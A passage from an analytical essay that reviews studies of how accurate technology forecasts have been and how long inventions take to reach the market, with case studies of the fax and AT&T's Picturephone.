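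The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and command systems, averaged 0.87, while forecasts about physical ones, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. The gap was widest between sensing (0.95) and weapons that hit targets in direct view (0.50). Kott and Perconti seem to have settled on the two groups after comparing the scores, which makes their significance test (*P* = 0.0044) weaker evidence than it looks. But Albright had found a similar gap in forecasts from a different generation, so the gap is probably real.

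They also report a higher figure, 89%, for the share of forecasts that pointed to research areas that were still active and had made progress. That is a weak test, since a technology can attract research money for decades without working.

Kott and Perconti's figure of 0.76 is much higher than the success rates Fye and colleagues found, which were 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and only 14% beyond that. Most of the difference comes from the scoring rules. Suppose a forecast made in 1996 said that armies would have a certain weapon in 2020. Under Fye and colleagues' 30% rule, the weapon would have to appear between about 2013 and 2027, while Kott and Perconti accept any year up to 2020. If the weapon was on sale in 2005, Kott and Perconti count the forecast as a success, but under the 30% rule it fails because the forecast date was 15 years too late.

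The two studies also cover different horizons. Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, while nearly all of the military forecasts that Kott and Perconti assessed looked at least 20 years ahead. The military forecasters may also have known their subject better.

| Graders | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, made in 1967 for 2000 | average rating of 2 or better from eight judges | about 45% overall, about 80% in computing and communication |
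| Fye and colleagues | dated technology events | within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, made in 1991–2000 for 2020 | tested, on sale or in use by 2020 | 0.76 overall, 0.87 for information, 0.65 for physical |

The 0.76 figure is somewhat reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a technology will exist by a distant deadline, but the 14% figure is a better guide to the date it will arrive. Long forecasts did worse in that study even though the rule gave them more leeway. A 15-year forecast could be off by 4.5 years in either direction, and a five-year forecast by 1.5.

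Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the time horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. They found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. New Space Economy reports that in the Tauri Group's study, extending a measured trend predicted timing better than asking people for their opinion. This fits Albright's explanation for computing, where there was a trend to extend.

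### Three ways to grade Ray Kurzweil

In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a long list of predictions for the following decade. Hines, a futurist who collects forecasters' assessments of their own predictions, reports that Kurzweil rated 78% of his as exactly right and 3% as wrong. Luu quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis giving what looks like the same count, with 115 of 147 predictions correct. Another 12 were off by a year or two, and counting those as correct gives the 86% that Kurzweil's admirers often repeat. Luu graded the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and found 7% correct.

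Part of the gap comes from grading different predictions. Luu's list may differ from the 147 predictions. Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade the predictions for 2019, which is a separate test because those predictions may have little to do with the ones that failed for 2009.

Graders can disagree about the same list of predictions. Yudkowsky's *Disappointment in the Future* (2008) reproduces 31 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, and several readers scored them in the comments. One found 2 correct on a strict reading and 9 on a generous one. The scores depended heavily on how readers interpreted words like "commonly" and "routinely", and on whether they counted a mobile phone as a computer. The prediction that people would mainly use portable computers looks good if phones count, but several items on the list fail together if they don't.

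Another reader credited Kurzweil with 6 of the 7 purely technical predictions but only 5 of the 24 that depended on what people would buy or do. This reader thought that in most of those failures the technology existed but people hadn't taken it up. Dictation software, for example, had become very accurate by 2008, but most people still preferred to type. Kurzweil was therefore much better at forecasting capability than deployment, and a grader who counts a working product as success will score him far higher than one who requires most homes to have it.

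So many of the 31 items depended on speech recognition that they weren't really separate tests. Kurzweil expected people to dictate most of their text, deaf people to read live transcripts and telephones to translate as people spoke. He got all of these wrong because of one mistaken assumption about how quickly the software would improve and how much people would like it. Speech recognition was also his own field of expertise, which is awkward for Luu's conclusion that the better predictors had deep knowledge of their subject. Luu chose those predictors from memory, because everyone on his original list of famous futurists had done badly, and he admits that this may have biased the comparison.

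The other reason for the gap is that Kurzweil graded his own predictions. Other forecasters have done the same. Hines reports that he, his colleagues and the editor Ed Cornish all rated themselves about 67% accurate, and he was surprised when he reread the Albright panel's assessment of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. Luu's 7% may be harsh, but none of the readers who went through the 31 items counted more than 11 as correct. The 86% isn't a credible measure of how well Kurzweil predicted life in 2009.

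### RAND's 1964 survey

Forecast dates can also be wrong in relation to one another. In 1963 and 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked experts what the next fifty years would bring. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) says that 82 of the about 150 people approached gave answers. They were divided into six panels, and each panel filled in four questionnaires about two months apart. Between rounds the experts saw a summary of the group's answers, and sometimes the reasons for unusual ones, and could change their own. This method, called the Delphi technique, spares people from disagreeing with an eminent colleague in person.

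Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert thought an event had a 50% chance of happening, then reported the median and the range that contained the middle half of the answers. This range shows only how much the experts disagreed with one another. It is not a margin of error, because the experts could all agree and still be wrong.

The experts got some forecasts about right. Evans, in *Asking the wrong questions*, mentions air traffic control, automated trains and computerised tax collection. Other forecasts were much too early. The median date was 1986 for controlled fusion power and 1994 for general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases, but neither had arrived by 2000. Gordon and Helmer combined the medians into a picture of 1984 that included a permanent base on the Moon.

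Evans was more struck by the order of the forecasts, which put easy problems decades after hard ones. The automation panel expected household robots, machine translation and automatic medical diagnosis by 1990, and a machine with a genius-level IQ by 2000. It did not expect newspapers to be faxed to homes until about 2020, or centralised wiretapping until 2030, if ever.

The newspaper is particularly strange, because American enthusiasts had promoted radio receivers that printed one at home in the late 1930s. Perhaps the panel meant widespread use and remembered that the public hadn't wanted the receivers. On wiretapping, the panel may have been guessing more about what people would tolerate than about what engineers could build. The questionnaire didn't require the experts to separate public acceptance from technical feasibility.

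Adding a fixed number of years to every forecast would not correct the experts' errors, because they predicted the inventions in the wrong order. Moving the date for robots later would also move the date for the newspaper later by the same amount.

Evans thinks the experts imagined a separate machine for each job and didn't foresee that a general-purpose computer would do most of those jobs. The automation list omits both the internet and the mobile phone, although a telephone manager in Ohio had told his local paper in 1963 that a pocket telephone existed in the laboratory. Gordon and Helmer had said at the start that their method couldn't uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

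The experts' forecasts converged in the later rounds, but that isn't evidence that they became more accurate. In the second round, the median date for widespread use of drugs to change personality was 2050. Two rounds later, after some rewording and feedback, it was 1983, a change of 67 years that nothing in psychiatry during those few months could have justified.

The population panel is a useful test of expert opinion against extrapolation. Its members expected growth to slow, and their median forecast for 2000 was about 5.1 billion people. Gordon and Helmer noticed that extending past growth gave a higher number. The actual population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate of the early 1960s, would have brought it to 6.4 billion, so a crude extrapolation would have been closer than the panel's median.

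### Famous dismissals of flight and nuclear energy

People who think experts are too cautious tend to cite a few examples from physics and aviation. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atom, called harnessing atomic energy "moonshine". Leo Szilard is usually said to have thought of the chain reaction by the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi told Szilard that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", but in December 1942 he directed the first one. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that men wouldn't fly for fifty years, but he flew in 1903.

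The philosopher Toby Ord tells these stories in *The Precipice*, and Yudkowsky used them earlier in an essay about AI. Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020) replies to both. Aird agrees that confident dismissals by experts are unreliable, but he finds the stories less clear than they first appear.

Ord's own footnotes give many of the reasons to doubt these examples. Szilard was looking for a chain reaction partly because Rutherford's remark had annoyed him, and historians disagree about how much Szilard worked out that soon. Rutherford may even have been hiding his real opinion to keep others away from a weapon. Fermi, when asked what he meant by "remote possibility", said ten percent, and a single chain reaction isn't enough to show that this estimate was wrong. The Wright story rests on a 1908 speech in which Wilbur recalled something he had said to his brother seven years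 earlier, and he may have been exaggerating or just fed up.

Aird's better objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky probably went looking for failures, or already knew of some because other people had looked for them. Among all the predictions ever made, a searcher could find a few serious mistakes whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The stories show that experts can be badly wrong shortly before an invention, but they are very weak evidence of how often this happens.

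In the replies to *Failures in technology forecasting*, one reader points out that even hand-picked cases are useful evidence if the set they come from is small. If there have been only a hundred really important technologies, and aircraft and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important technologies took almost everyone by surprise. That may be plenty for someone worried about a disaster, but it is only a minimum. Another reader says that an expert who thinks a probability is 10% but tells the public it is "remote" misleads people just as much as one who gets the probability wrong. This is true, but asking experts for a number would correct only the vague wording and not a wrong estimate.

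Gwern argues in *Technology Forecasting* that such mistakes are to be expected because pessimists tend to imagine one route to an invention and show that it's blocked, while the inventor needs only one route that works. Szilard's chain reaction is a good example. But the argument works best for predicting whether something will ever be invented. It can't be used to predict when, and many inventions with several possible routes have still taken decades.

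Lists of successes have the same weakness. Newspapers in 2014 praised Isaac Asimov for predictions he had made fifty years earlier, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had scored them systematically. We remember Mark Sullivan's 1953 description of a portable telephone because it came true, but nobody reprints the wrong guesses that telephone executives made that year.

### Are the dates usually too early?

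More than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener predicted missed their deadline, as did many of those predicted by Kurzweil and RAND. These misses don't necessarily mean that forecasters generally expect technologies too soon.

The designs of these studies make that conclusion shaky. The graders mostly checked whether something had happened by a certain year, so they counted a forecast as wrong if its date was too early but not if it was too late. They also started from lists of predictions, which leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and say that failing to foresee a technology is as bad as predicting one that never appears.

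One project, TechCast, reported errors in both directions. It forecast when technologies would reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, and its average error for forecasts ten years ahead was "+3/−1 years". Plus probably means that adoption came later than forecast, in which case the forecasts leaned slightly early. These are TechCast's own figures, though, and the project apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

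Published predictions are less accurate than those of forecasters as a group because of how publishers select them. As a reader of *Disappointment in the Future* points out, publishers can choose from many authors and prefer exciting ones, who tend to expect fast change. Some of these authors don't seem to learn from their misses. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he had moved the date to 2029, about 18 years later than he first predicted.

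There is good evidence that people who publish lists of future inventions expect the ambitious ones too early, especially those that have to do physical work or require people to change their habits. The evidence doesn't apply to forecasters in general. In 1980, AT&T and Motorola, which had money at stake and weren't trying to excite readers, greatly underestimated the size of a market.

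## How many years inventions have taken

Published averages for how long inventions took range from six to 43 years. The researchers measured between different stages, chose different kinds of product and mostly left out failures. A forecaster who wants to use one of these averages to correct predictions that are too early therefore needs to know what it measures.

### From prototype to first sale

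Roland Ortt, who helped devise the three-phase model, counts from the first demonstration of a working technology. Ortt and Schoormans found that their five communication technologies took seven to ten years on average to reach a first sale. *Exploring the Innovation Phase of Radically-new High-tech Products* (Moschos, 2016) cites Ortt's later work for an average of ten years, and Ortt and Egyedi found 12.5 years for their fifty products.

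Other estimates are much longer. According to Ortt and Schoormans, Mansfield estimated 10 to 15 years from invention to the start of commercial development, and Utterback and Brown estimated another five to eight years to reach the market, for a total of 15 to 23 years. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, studied 30 innovations that created new markets in the United States. Ortt and Schoormans give the study's average time from invention to first sale as 28 years. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, give it as 30, perhaps because they rounded it.

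### From first sale to take-off

Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, used a consistent rule to date the take-off of new household goods. They chose the first year in which a product's percentage sales growth crossed a threshold, which they set lower for products with larger sales. They varied the threshold because tripling from a thousand sales to three thousand may mean very little, while a much smaller percentage rise on a million sales can be a real take-off.

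The 16 products in their sample that went on sale after the Second World War took an average of six years to take off, compared with 18 years for those that went on sale before it. At take-off, the post-war products had reached only 1.7% of their market on average, so they were still a long way from the mass market.

*Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) lists the period of low sales before take-off for 30 American markets, both industrial and household. The personal computer, for example, went on sale in 1974 and took off in 1982, when sales rose by 291% to over 3 million. Measured this way, the period before take-off averaged 14 years across the 30 markets, with a median of ten. The compact disc player took only two years, while the electric blanket, on sale from 1915, took 37.

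### From prototype to wide use

*Has the Period from Invention to Large-scale Production of Breakthrough Technologies Changed?* (Ortt and Kromhout, 2007) measured the time from prototype to large-scale production for 53 technologies first demonstrated between 1837 and 1998. Excluding two outliers, the average was 16 years, with large differences between cases. *Are the Pre-Diffusion Phases Shortening?* (Ortt, 2010) gives the same average for what looks like the same sample. For the fifty products that Ortt and Egyedi studied, the average was 20 years, including 7.5 years from first sale to large-scale production.

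A few very slow cases can produce a difference of that size. The fax took 113 years from its first transmitted image to its take-off in Japan. Adding it to 51 products that averaged 16 years would raise the average to nearly 18 but barely change the median.

Gross and colleagues followed their 13 technologies further, until the number in use reached 20% of its peak. That took between 20 years, for the LCD television, and 69, for the car, with a median of 32. The median time was 18 years before first sale and 18 years after it, which don't add up to 32 because the medians of two parts need not sum to the median of the whole. Both periods varied widely between technologies. Compact fluorescent light bulbs went on sale five years after the first laboratory test, while solar panels for the electricity grid took 37 years. After first sale, the video recorder took eight years to reach 20% of its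 peak use and the car took 46.

Bento and Wilson found that the "formative phase" of 16 energy technologies lasted an average of 22 years. This is the period of experiments and early sales before a technology is established, which they judge partly by when it reaches 10% of its eventual market.

Axios' *The long road to clean energy innovation* reports the International Energy Agency's finding that solar panels and batteries for electric cars took about three decades from first prototype to commercial use. It also reports a range of 18 to more than 100 years, but that range is a projection, not a record of how long past inventions took. It estimates how long technologies such as electric long-haul lorries will take to get from a prototype to 1% of the market in whichever country moves first. The projection assumes that the world starts immediately on a path to net-zero emissions by 2070,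 and that shortages of money and political instability don't interrupt the work.

For the last stage, *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* estimates how long 31 household products took to go from 10% to 90% of the highest share of homes they would ever reach. It estimates 13.8 years for a product that was in 5% of homes in 1946.

| Study | From | To | Sample | Average (years) | Range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
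| Ortt and Schoormans | first demonstration | first sale | 5 communication technologies | 7–10 | 1–16 |
| Ortt and Egyedi | first demonstration | first sale | 50 high-tech products | 12.5 | under 1 to at least 21 |
| Agarwal and Bayus | invention | first sale | 30 US innovations | 28 or 30 | – |
| Golder and Tellis | first sale | take-off | household goods | 18 pre-war, 6 post-war | – |
| Bayus and colleagues | first sale | take-off | 30 US markets | 14 | 2–37 |
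| Ortt and Egyedi | first sale | large-scale production | 50 high-tech products | 7.5 | 0 to at least 30 |
| Ortt and Kromhout | first demonstration | large-scale production | 53 technologies, less two outliers | 16 | – |
| Bento and Wilson | early experiments | established in the market | 16 energy technologies | 22 | – |
| International Energy Agency, in Axios | first prototype | commercial use | solar panels and car batteries | about 30 | – |
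| Gross and colleagues | first laboratory test | 20% of peak use | 13 technologies | 32 (median) | 20–69 |
| *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* | 10% of highest share | 90% of highest share | 31 household goods | 13.8 (in 5% of homes by 1946) | – |

### Why the averages disagree

The widest gap in the table is between Ortt's estimate of about ten years from prototype to first sale and the 28 years that Agarwal and Bayus found. Both are supposed to cover the same interval, but "invention" can mean different things. Bayus and colleagues date the idea of the personal computer to the 1950s, its technical feasibility to the 1960s, and its first sale to 1974. Counting from the idea rather than from when it became technically possible adds about ten years to the lag.

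The date of first sale varies just as much. For four technologies that appear in more than one study, it is possible to work out the shortest and longest lags that the researchers' dates allow:

| Technology | Shortest lag to first sale | Longest lag to first sale |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 5 years (1885 to 1890) | 23 years (1885 to the Ford Model T in 1908) |
| Radio | about 4 years | 23 years (1896 to 1919) |
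| Television | 6 years (electronic demonstration in 1929 to regular German broadcasts in 1935) | 26 years (cathode-ray display in 1912 to American sets in 1938) |
| Mobile phone | 13 years (Bell Labs concept in 1970 to 1983) | 21 years (first cellular system in 1962 to 1983) |

The shorter lags average about seven years and the longer ones about 23. That difference of about 16 years is close to the difference between Ortt's average and Agarwal and Bayus's, so definitions alone could explain most of the disagreement.

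Two studies give different dates for the first sale of the car. Gross and colleagues put it at 1908, when Ford began to produce the Model T, because the industry had grown little before then. Bayus and colleagues put it at 1890, and the takeoff in sales just after 1908. Adding the first study's 23 years of development to the second's 19 years of slow sales would give 42 years, but it would count most of the 1890s and 1900s twice.

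Researchers can also get a shorter lag by defining the product more narrowly. Ortt and Egyedi list the microwave oven among products that reached the market by 1950. Bayus and colleagues count only the home microwave oven, which by their dates went on sale in 1970 and took off six years later. This explains why the microwave has one of the shorter lags in their list, although Schnaars used it as an example of a product that took more than twenty years to catch on.

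Estimates also depend on the end point. Gross and colleagues give solar panels 55 years, nearly twice the Energy Agency's three decades, because they count until panels were in wide use in Germany in 2009. Their rule of 20% of the peak also makes old products seem slower to spread. Americans had 53 million household vehicles in 1954, roughly one for every three people, but 258 million by 2014. The car therefore reaches the threshold only in 1954, partly because population and income kept growing for another sixty years. Gross and colleagues write that this result surprised them. The rule makes products whose numbers are still rising seem faster to spread than they really are, because 20% of their peak so far is less than 20% of their eventual peak.

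Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between industries. In Gross and colleagues' sample, the median time from laboratory to wide use was 43 years for ways of generating electricity and 27 for everything else, probably in part because power stations last for decades and their owners are slow to replace them. Gas-fired plants took 46 years in Britain, but a European restriction on burning gas for electricity accounts for 15 of those years. Gross and colleagues also cite Wilson and Grubler's estimate that whole clusters of new energy technologies have taken 80 to 130 years to dominate the world market.

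### The missing failures

Nearly all these averages come from technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues left out failures on purpose, mainly because data on successful products is better. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, all the innovations in Agarwal and Bayus's sample led to successful new markets. Ortt's measure has the same limitation, since a product that never reached large-scale production has no end date.

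Averages that count only successful inventions are a poor guide to a new technology's chances. Suppose ten prototypes are built in the same year and five reach the mass market, after 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years. The successes take 20 years on average, but only three of the ten prototypes reach the mass market within 20 years, so a new prototype's chance of doing so is 30%.

The average also leaves out successes that haven't happened yet. Suppose five prototypes took an average of 20 years to reach the mass market, and a sixth takes 60. The average for all six is almost 27 years, but a researcher who did the study in year 40 would have missed the sixth prototype.

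Gross and colleagues list LED lights at 24 years, the time from invention to 2016. LEDs then made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes and had not reached the team's own threshold, so the 24 years are a minimum. Without LEDs, the median for the other 12 technologies is 35.5 years instead of 32.

### Are the lags getting shorter?

Ortt and Kromhout studied cases spanning about 150 years and found no evidence that the time from prototype to large-scale production has shortened, despite the common belief that technologies now arrive faster. They suggest that companies and governments may be spending more on research without getting any single technology to market sooner.

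Studies of the later stages do find a speed-up. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* measures it with *r*, the speed constant of the logistic curve. The average *r* for the 31 household products was 0.48, and *r* rose by about 0.09 every ten years. The 13.8 years for a product of 1946 to go from 10% to 90% of homes imply an *r* of about 0.32. If *r* rose by 0.09 a decade from there, a product that reached 5% of homes in 1980 would have had an *r* of about 0.62 and taken about seven years.

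This is compatible with Ortt's result, which measures the time up to the start of large-scale production. The period measured here starts later, when the product has already reached a tenth of its eventual market. Engineers may need as long as ever to get a prototype into mass production, even if the public then buys the product twice as fast.

The same goes for evidence about countries. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn compared when countries adopted new technologies, and found that newer ones tended to arrive sooner after their invention. Much of that delay is the time a technology takes to spread from the first country that used it to the others, which Ortt doesn't measure. This can take a long time. *Global Takeoff of New Products*, which covers 16 products in 31 countries, reports large differences in time to take-off between developed and developing countries, with Japan and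 Norway the quickest. If technologies now spread between countries faster, Comin and Hobijn's lags would shrink without any change in Ortt's.

The difference in stages can't explain everything, though. Golder and Tellis found that the time from first sale to take-off fell from 18 years to six, and that time is part of the period Ortt measured. The markets in Bayus and colleagues' list show a similar drop, from an average of 19 years for the 15 that opened before 1946 to nine years for the 15 that opened later.

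Most of the drop from 19 years to nine appears to be real, although slow products could be missing from the recent group. A product that went on sale in 1980 and took thirty years to take off couldn't have appeared in a study from 2007. This hardly affects the eight markets that opened between 1946 and 1960, which averaged 11 years. They had more than forty years to take off before the study came out, and even the slowest pre-war market took only 37. The missing products could matter for the seven markets that opened from 1970 onwards, which averaged about six years.

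The pre-war products also went on sale at a bad time. Dishwashers came out in 1915 and clothes dryers in 1935, but neither took off until the Second World War was ending or over. The Depression and the war probably kept many families from buying appliances. If so, part of the speed-up was a return to normal conditions, which is no reason to expect lags to keep shrinking.

There are two plausible reasons why these results differ from Ortt's. First, Golder and Tellis studied only household goods, while Ortt's cases seem to include many materials, medicines and components, judging from the list he and Egyedi published. Second, 53 cases may be too few to reveal a moderate change when the lags vary so much. If individual lags typically differ from the average by 12 years, a fall of less than about six or seven years between the older and newer halves of the sample wouldn't stand out from chance.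 Ortt and Kromhout's "no proof" of shortening therefore doesn't show that the lags stayed the same.

Postwar American household goods almost certainly took off sooner than prewar ones, and then spread faster. But there is no good evidence that prototypes in general now reach mass production sooner. Gross and colleagues found that their more recent products were quicker, but they warn that the sample is small and that their 20% rule makes products that are still growing look quicker than they are. This evidence is also of little use for judging the present century, because Ortt's newest technology dates from 1998 and the newest market in Bayus and colleagues' list opened in 1984.

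### Choosing a figure

The first step in choosing a figure is to identify the stage being forecast, because choosing the wrong one can cause an error of decades. If a crude prototype has just been shown to work and the question is when people will be able to buy the product, Ortt's 10 to 12.5 years is the best match. Agarwal and Bayus's 28 years is probably counted from an earlier point, closer to an idea. If the product is already on sale and the question is when sales will take off, the post-war averages of six to nine years are more relevant, at least for the United States. For wide use, Gross and colleagues' median of 32 years is a reasonable start, though its endpoint, 20% of peak use, may be well short of half of all households.

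After the stage a product has reached, the most useful thing to know is whether it replaces something people already use. In Gross and colleagues' sample, replacements such as the LCD television took a median of 27 years to go from invention to wide use, while products that had to create a new market took 35.5. Bento and Wilson also found that energy technologies had shorter formative phases if they could readily substitute for an existing technology. Neither the initial cost nor the size of the units seemed to explain the differences.

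The direction of this effect is believable, but the 8.5-year gap isn't reliable. Gross and colleagues had only four new-market products, and two of them, the cash machine and the video recorder, took less than three decades. They also counted the mobile phone as a replacement, presumably for the landline, although Ortt and Schoormans treat mobile communication as a breakthrough that created a new market. Moving the mobile phone to the new-market group changes the medians to 25.5 and 29 years, which cuts the gap to 3.5 years.

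In their fifty cases, Ortt and Egyedi found no direct relationship between the infrastructure a product required and the length of either phase before large-scale production. Complexity made no clear difference either. Gross and colleagues, however, expect products that need new infrastructure to take longer, as do Ortt and Schoormans.

Among the 23 products that depended heavily on a larger system, those whose industry already had more standards and regulations they could use tended to get from first sale to large-scale production faster (a correlation of 0.51). Among the 27 that could work more or less alone, there was almost no relationship (0.08). Text messaging, for example, had this advantage because it used a channel that telephone networks already had for controlling traffic. A forecaster should therefore ask what the product can connect to when it goes on sale, instead of adding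 a fixed delay for anything that needs a network.

Software is the hardest kind of invention to match with examples from these studies. Among Ortt and Egyedi's fifty products, the closest to software is text messaging, and Gross and colleagues' 13 technologies are all physical. A program doesn't need a factory, so it could well get from first sale to wide use faster than these averages suggest, but we can't estimate how much faster from them.

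## What delays a working prototype

An average lag is a poor guide to any single product. The compact disc player took off two years after it went on sale, while the electric blanket took 37. To judge which of them a new product will resemble, a forecaster has to find out what still stands between the prototype and its users. There are six common causes of delay to check:

| Cause | Question to ask | Example |
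|---|---|---|
| Missing complementary parts | What else do users need before this is any good to them? | Video calls at home needed cameras and fast connections, which few homes had before the 2000s |
| Cost | How does the price compare with what people use now? | Concorde, in service from 1976, crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of a Boeing 747, but its fuel cost at least 15 times as much per passenger mile |
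| Low reliability | How often does it fail, and how much failure will users put up with? | A machine recognised spoken digits in 1952, but voice assistants reached ordinary phones only around 2011 |
| Too few other users | Is it useful to someone whose friends don't have one? | A year after its launch in 1970, Pittsburgh had 33 Picturephones |
| Standards and regulation | What can it connect to, and who has to permit it? | Offices adopted the fax widely after manufacturers agreed on common standards around 1980 |
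| Lack of demand | Would people use it if it were cheap and worked well? | Congress didn't want the vote-counting machine that Thomas Edison patented in 1869 |

Kline and Rosenberg write in *An Overview of Innovation* that an invention must work to succeed economically, but that working is not enough. They discuss two inventions that worked, Concorde and a machine of Edison's that would have counted votes almost instantly. Several congressmen told Edison that his machine was the last thing they wanted.

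Cost is the easiest of the six to track. In 1986, Kline and Rosenberg thought power companies wouldn't adopt solar energy widely until its cost fell roughly tenfold, close to the price of other sources. They gave no date, but a forecaster could have followed the price each year as the gap closed. Lack of demand is much harder to measure in advance. Ortt and Schoormans warn that consumer research is unreliable for breakthrough products because people often don't understand how the product would change their daily lives.

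### The fax

Alexander Bain patented the fax in 1843. According to Ortt and Schoormans, it was in commercial service by 1863 but took off only around 1960, in Japan. Thean (2016), in *Reading Room*, summarising the work of the historian Jonathan Coopersmith, says that faxing didn't really catch on until the 1980s. The dates probably differ because the first marks the start of steep growth in one country and the second marks when the fax became a standard office tool in many. Either way, the fax took off more than a century after Bain's patent.

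For most of that time the fax had only a small market. According to Technology and Society's *Faxed*, a review of Coopersmith's history of the machine, news organisations and armed forces used it consistently from the First World War onwards. They had pictures and maps to send. Most businesses only wanted to send words, which they could already do by post and telegraph.

Telex, the main alternative to fax, was much worse in Japan because it couldn't handle the script. European offices had much the same fax technology available but adopted it later, which is fairly good evidence that Japan moved sooner because its alternative was worse. The script can't explain why Japan adopted fax when it did, though, because Japanese had been just as hard to telegraph in 1930. Fax machines probably had to become fast and clear enough first. Ortt and Schoormans describe steady improvement in both speed and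 clarity from 1902.

The next obstacle was that a fax machine is useless unless the person at the other end has a compatible one. Xerox introduced a modern commercial machine in 1964, but according to BRG's *Nervous System* (2018), wide adoption came with the international standards of the late 1970s and early 1980s. *Faxed* (2020), a summary of Coopersmith's book, credits Japanese companies with promoting those standards, and those companies later dominated the consumer market.

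American predictions about the fax were first too optimistic and then too pessimistic. President Eisenhower's Postmaster General promoted Speed Mail, a fax service that would carry letters across the country in hours, as the "next step in mail". IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) reports that the telegraph company Western Union opposed it, the main contractor managed it badly, and the Kennedy administration cancelled it in August 1961. By the late 1970s, many American companies had decided that the fax was a dying technology because personal computers would soon make offices paperless. Computers did make the fax nearly obsolete by 2010, but that took more than two decades, during which Japanese competitors sold the machines.

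Someone in 1950 could have predicted where the fax would become popular by asking which large group of businesses had the worst alternative to it, but could have done little more than guess when. In the late 1970s the date was easier to predict, because anyone in the industry could see manufacturers negotiating a common standard.

### Whether standards slow a new product or speed it up

Standards may help a new product, as they seem to have helped the fax, and regulations may delay it. The mobile phone, for example, waited years for the US government to allocate frequencies. Ortt and Egyedi tested both ideas on their fifty products by looking at the standards and regulations each industry had before the new product appeared.

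Two experts scored each product on how much it could use existing standards and regulations. The scores did not correlate with the time from prototype to first sale (−0.006), but products that could use fewer standards and regulations tended to take longer to get from first sale to large-scale production. That correlation was 0.30 across all fifty products and 0.51 among those that depended heavily on a larger system.

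Ortt and Egyedi argue that existing rules delay an invention's first sale but help it afterwards. The mobile phone, which had many standards to draw on, was slow to reach the market but then went straight into large-scale production. The plasma screen, which had few, went on sale quickly but took another 30 years to reach large-scale production, while several plasma designs competed with one another and with liquid crystal displays.

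The two cases fit the explanation less well than they seem to. Existing rules, which served broadcasters and the emergency services, delayed the mobile phone, and new rules written for cellular networks later helped it. A common standard might have settled the contest between plasma designs, but plasma would still have had to compete with liquid crystal.

The correlation is also modest. At 0.30, it means existing standards account for about 9% of the variation in the lags. The experts scored each product after reading its history, so knowing how long it took could have influenced their scores. Still, the data don't support expecting a long wait after first sale just because regulation exists. The finding doesn't cover standards that an industry writes for the new product itself, such as those the fax needed.

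### The Picturephone

AT&T's video telephone had nearly every problem in the table. The company had a complete experimental system by 1963, according to Gizmodo's *A Brief History of the Videophone That Almost Was*, and showed it at the New York World's Fair in 1964. Staff picked visitors at random, let them try it for about ten minutes and interviewed them afterwards. The trials showed that the machine worked and gave AT&T some idea of how people reacted to it, but they couldn't show whether anyone would pay for it.

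The same year, AT&T opened public Picturephone booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that three minutes cost $16 to $27 and that demand was limited. In 1970 AT&T launched a version for homes and offices and predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, 1 million by 1980 and 3 million by the mid-1980s. The service had about 500 subscribers at its peak, and in 1973 AT&T gave up trying to sell it nationwide.

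Each videophone needed three pairs of wires instead of one, with an amplifier every mile, and the picture took up about 300 times as much transmission capacity as the sound. Users saw a black-and-white image about five inches square, slightly out of sync with the voice, and could not make long-distance video calls.

Picturephone owners also had very few people to call. Pittsburgh had 33 sets, so each owner could reach at most 32 others. This problem would have lasted for years even if the Picturephone had sold well. If a tenth of telephone users had bought one and people called one another at random, only one call in a hundred could have included a picture. In practice the share would have been higher, because companies would have bought sets for people who often spoke to each other, but most calls would still have been voice only.

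Noll, in *Anatomy of a failure*, rejects cost and technology as explanations. From market research and his own experience, he concludes that most customers had little need to see the person they were talking to, and that for some the picture may have made a call worse. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* also blames lack of demand, but it relies on Noll's work, so it isn't independent evidence. The failures of AT&T's colour VideoPhone in 1992 and a wireless version in 2000 give his view some support.

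But people did eventually take up video calling. Computerwoche's *Will videoconferencing replace the telephone?* describes how, by 2010, Skype had offered video calls for years to anyone with a computer and a cheap webcam, and Apple had just added them to the iPhone. The article expressed doubt that people would want video for every call, and they still don't. But during the 2020 lockdowns, video calling became an ordinary way to work and see relatives.

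Noll was probably right that a picture adds only a little to most calls, but cost also mattered. The small benefit couldn't justify a special telephone and a large bill. It was enough once people already owned the camera, screen and connection, and a video call cost almost nothing extra. A forecast that there is no demand for something may therefore be true only at a particular price.

AT&T had good reasons in 1970 to doubt its Picturephone forecast. It had run Picturephone booths for years, and the Picturephone, unlike car phones, had never had a long waiting list. The company also badly wanted a new product. According to NYU Poly Archives' *The Genesis of the Picturephone*, voice service had nearly reached every home, and AT&T hoped for a second revolution as large as the telephone's. About ten years later, it expected only 900,000 mobile phones in the United States by 2000, less than a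 third of the number of Picturephones it had expected by the mid-1980s.

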